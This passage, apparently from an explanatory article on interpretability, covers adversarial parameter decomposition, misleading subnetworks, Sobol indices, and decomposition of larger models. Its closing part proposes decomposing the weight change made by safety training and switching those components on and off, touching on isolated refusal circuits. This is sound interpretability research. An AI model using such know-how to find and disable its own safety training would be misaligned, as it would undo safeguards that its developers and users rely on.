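The components reproduce the model only approximately. With random masks, the prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84, roughly where the original model was after 27% of its training. A short adversarial search of 20 steps changes the output moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), while 320 steps destroy it (40.2). The researchers do not think complete robustness is desirable, since a thorough search can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they expect much more robustness is achievable.

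### Subnetworks that look sufficient

The adversarial test also casts doubt on other ways of finding subnetworks. After "The princess lost", the Goodfire model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched for the components behind this prediction without the adversarial step and found six. With only those six fully on, the probability rose to 0.895. With the other components at random strengths, it was 0.969. But when an adversary chose those strengths, it fell below 0.0005. A search with the adversarial step kept 150 components, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443.

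The six components are enough to produce the word, but the model actually uses many more, including some that suppress competing predictions. Braun and colleagues suspect that much of the research on subnetworks has this problem, because it relies on masks without an adversarial test. One warning sign is a subnetwork that performs better than the whole model. The refusal circuits that Yu and colleagues isolated, for example, refused far more often than the intact models.

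Sobol indices have a similar limitation because they average over random perturbations. In this example, random strengths hardly changed the prediction, so the other components could have low total indices even though some combination of them would change the answer completely.

### The difficulty of scaling up

Decomposing a model with billions of parameters may need a different method. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. To test whether the components were meaningful, they showed a language model four text examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

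| Model | Adversarial method | Activation-supported method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the training signal, which passes back from the model's final output through all the later layers. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition, trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It also ties each component to a feature in the model's activations, so the component is active only when the feature is present. In Qwen-3-8B, they selected the components that most affected a chosen feature and removed them from the weights. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. For the adversarial method the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

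The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adversarial method, which its developers tuned for whole models rather than single matrices. The alternative also gives up part of the original aim, because its training objective doesn't require the components to sum to the weights or the output to stay stable when several inactive components are removed. Cao and colleagues tried adding terms for these requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret and edit, but it is less certain that they describe everything the matrix does.

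### Sobol indices for learned components

Grouped indices could in principle be computed for parameter components. The following is a proposal, not a published method. The analyst gives each component a multiplier $m_c$ and perturbs the multipliers instead of the weights:

$$W(m) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Setting every multiplier to 1 gives the trained network. The multipliers can vary independently, so the variance divides cleanly among components and their interactions. Rotating or rescaling the network and transforming the components to match doesn't change the indices. But a new decomposition of the rotated network might find different components, so the analyst should also repeat the decomposition from several random starts.

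In ablations reported by Braun and colleagues, their model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing one component lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. If each component is on half the time, their first-order indices are 0.62 and 0.31, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.07. In log-odds, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint loss is 3.22, almost exactly their sum, so the interaction comes from measuring probability.

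A pick-freeze design with $N = 1{,}000$ would take about 10 million runs for all 10,000 components. That may be feasible for such a small model, but the perturbations would have to be gentle. The analyst would have to switch each component off no more than about once in 1,000 runs to leave all 205 important components at one token position untouched in 81% of runs. This model was also trained only to predict text, so it has no trained refusals to locate.

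The change that safety training made to a chat model is a more promising target. Braun and colleagues suggest decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. An analyst could then switch the components of that difference on and off at random. Switching them all off gives the model before safety training, and switching them all on gives the finished model. Both of these networks work, and the hybrids that Zong and colleagues built suggest that many mixtures in between would too. If the difference could be grouped into 100 components, a pick-freeze analysis would take 102,000 runs. The analysis would cover only what safety training changed, and it would need a decomposition method that works at the scale of a chat model.
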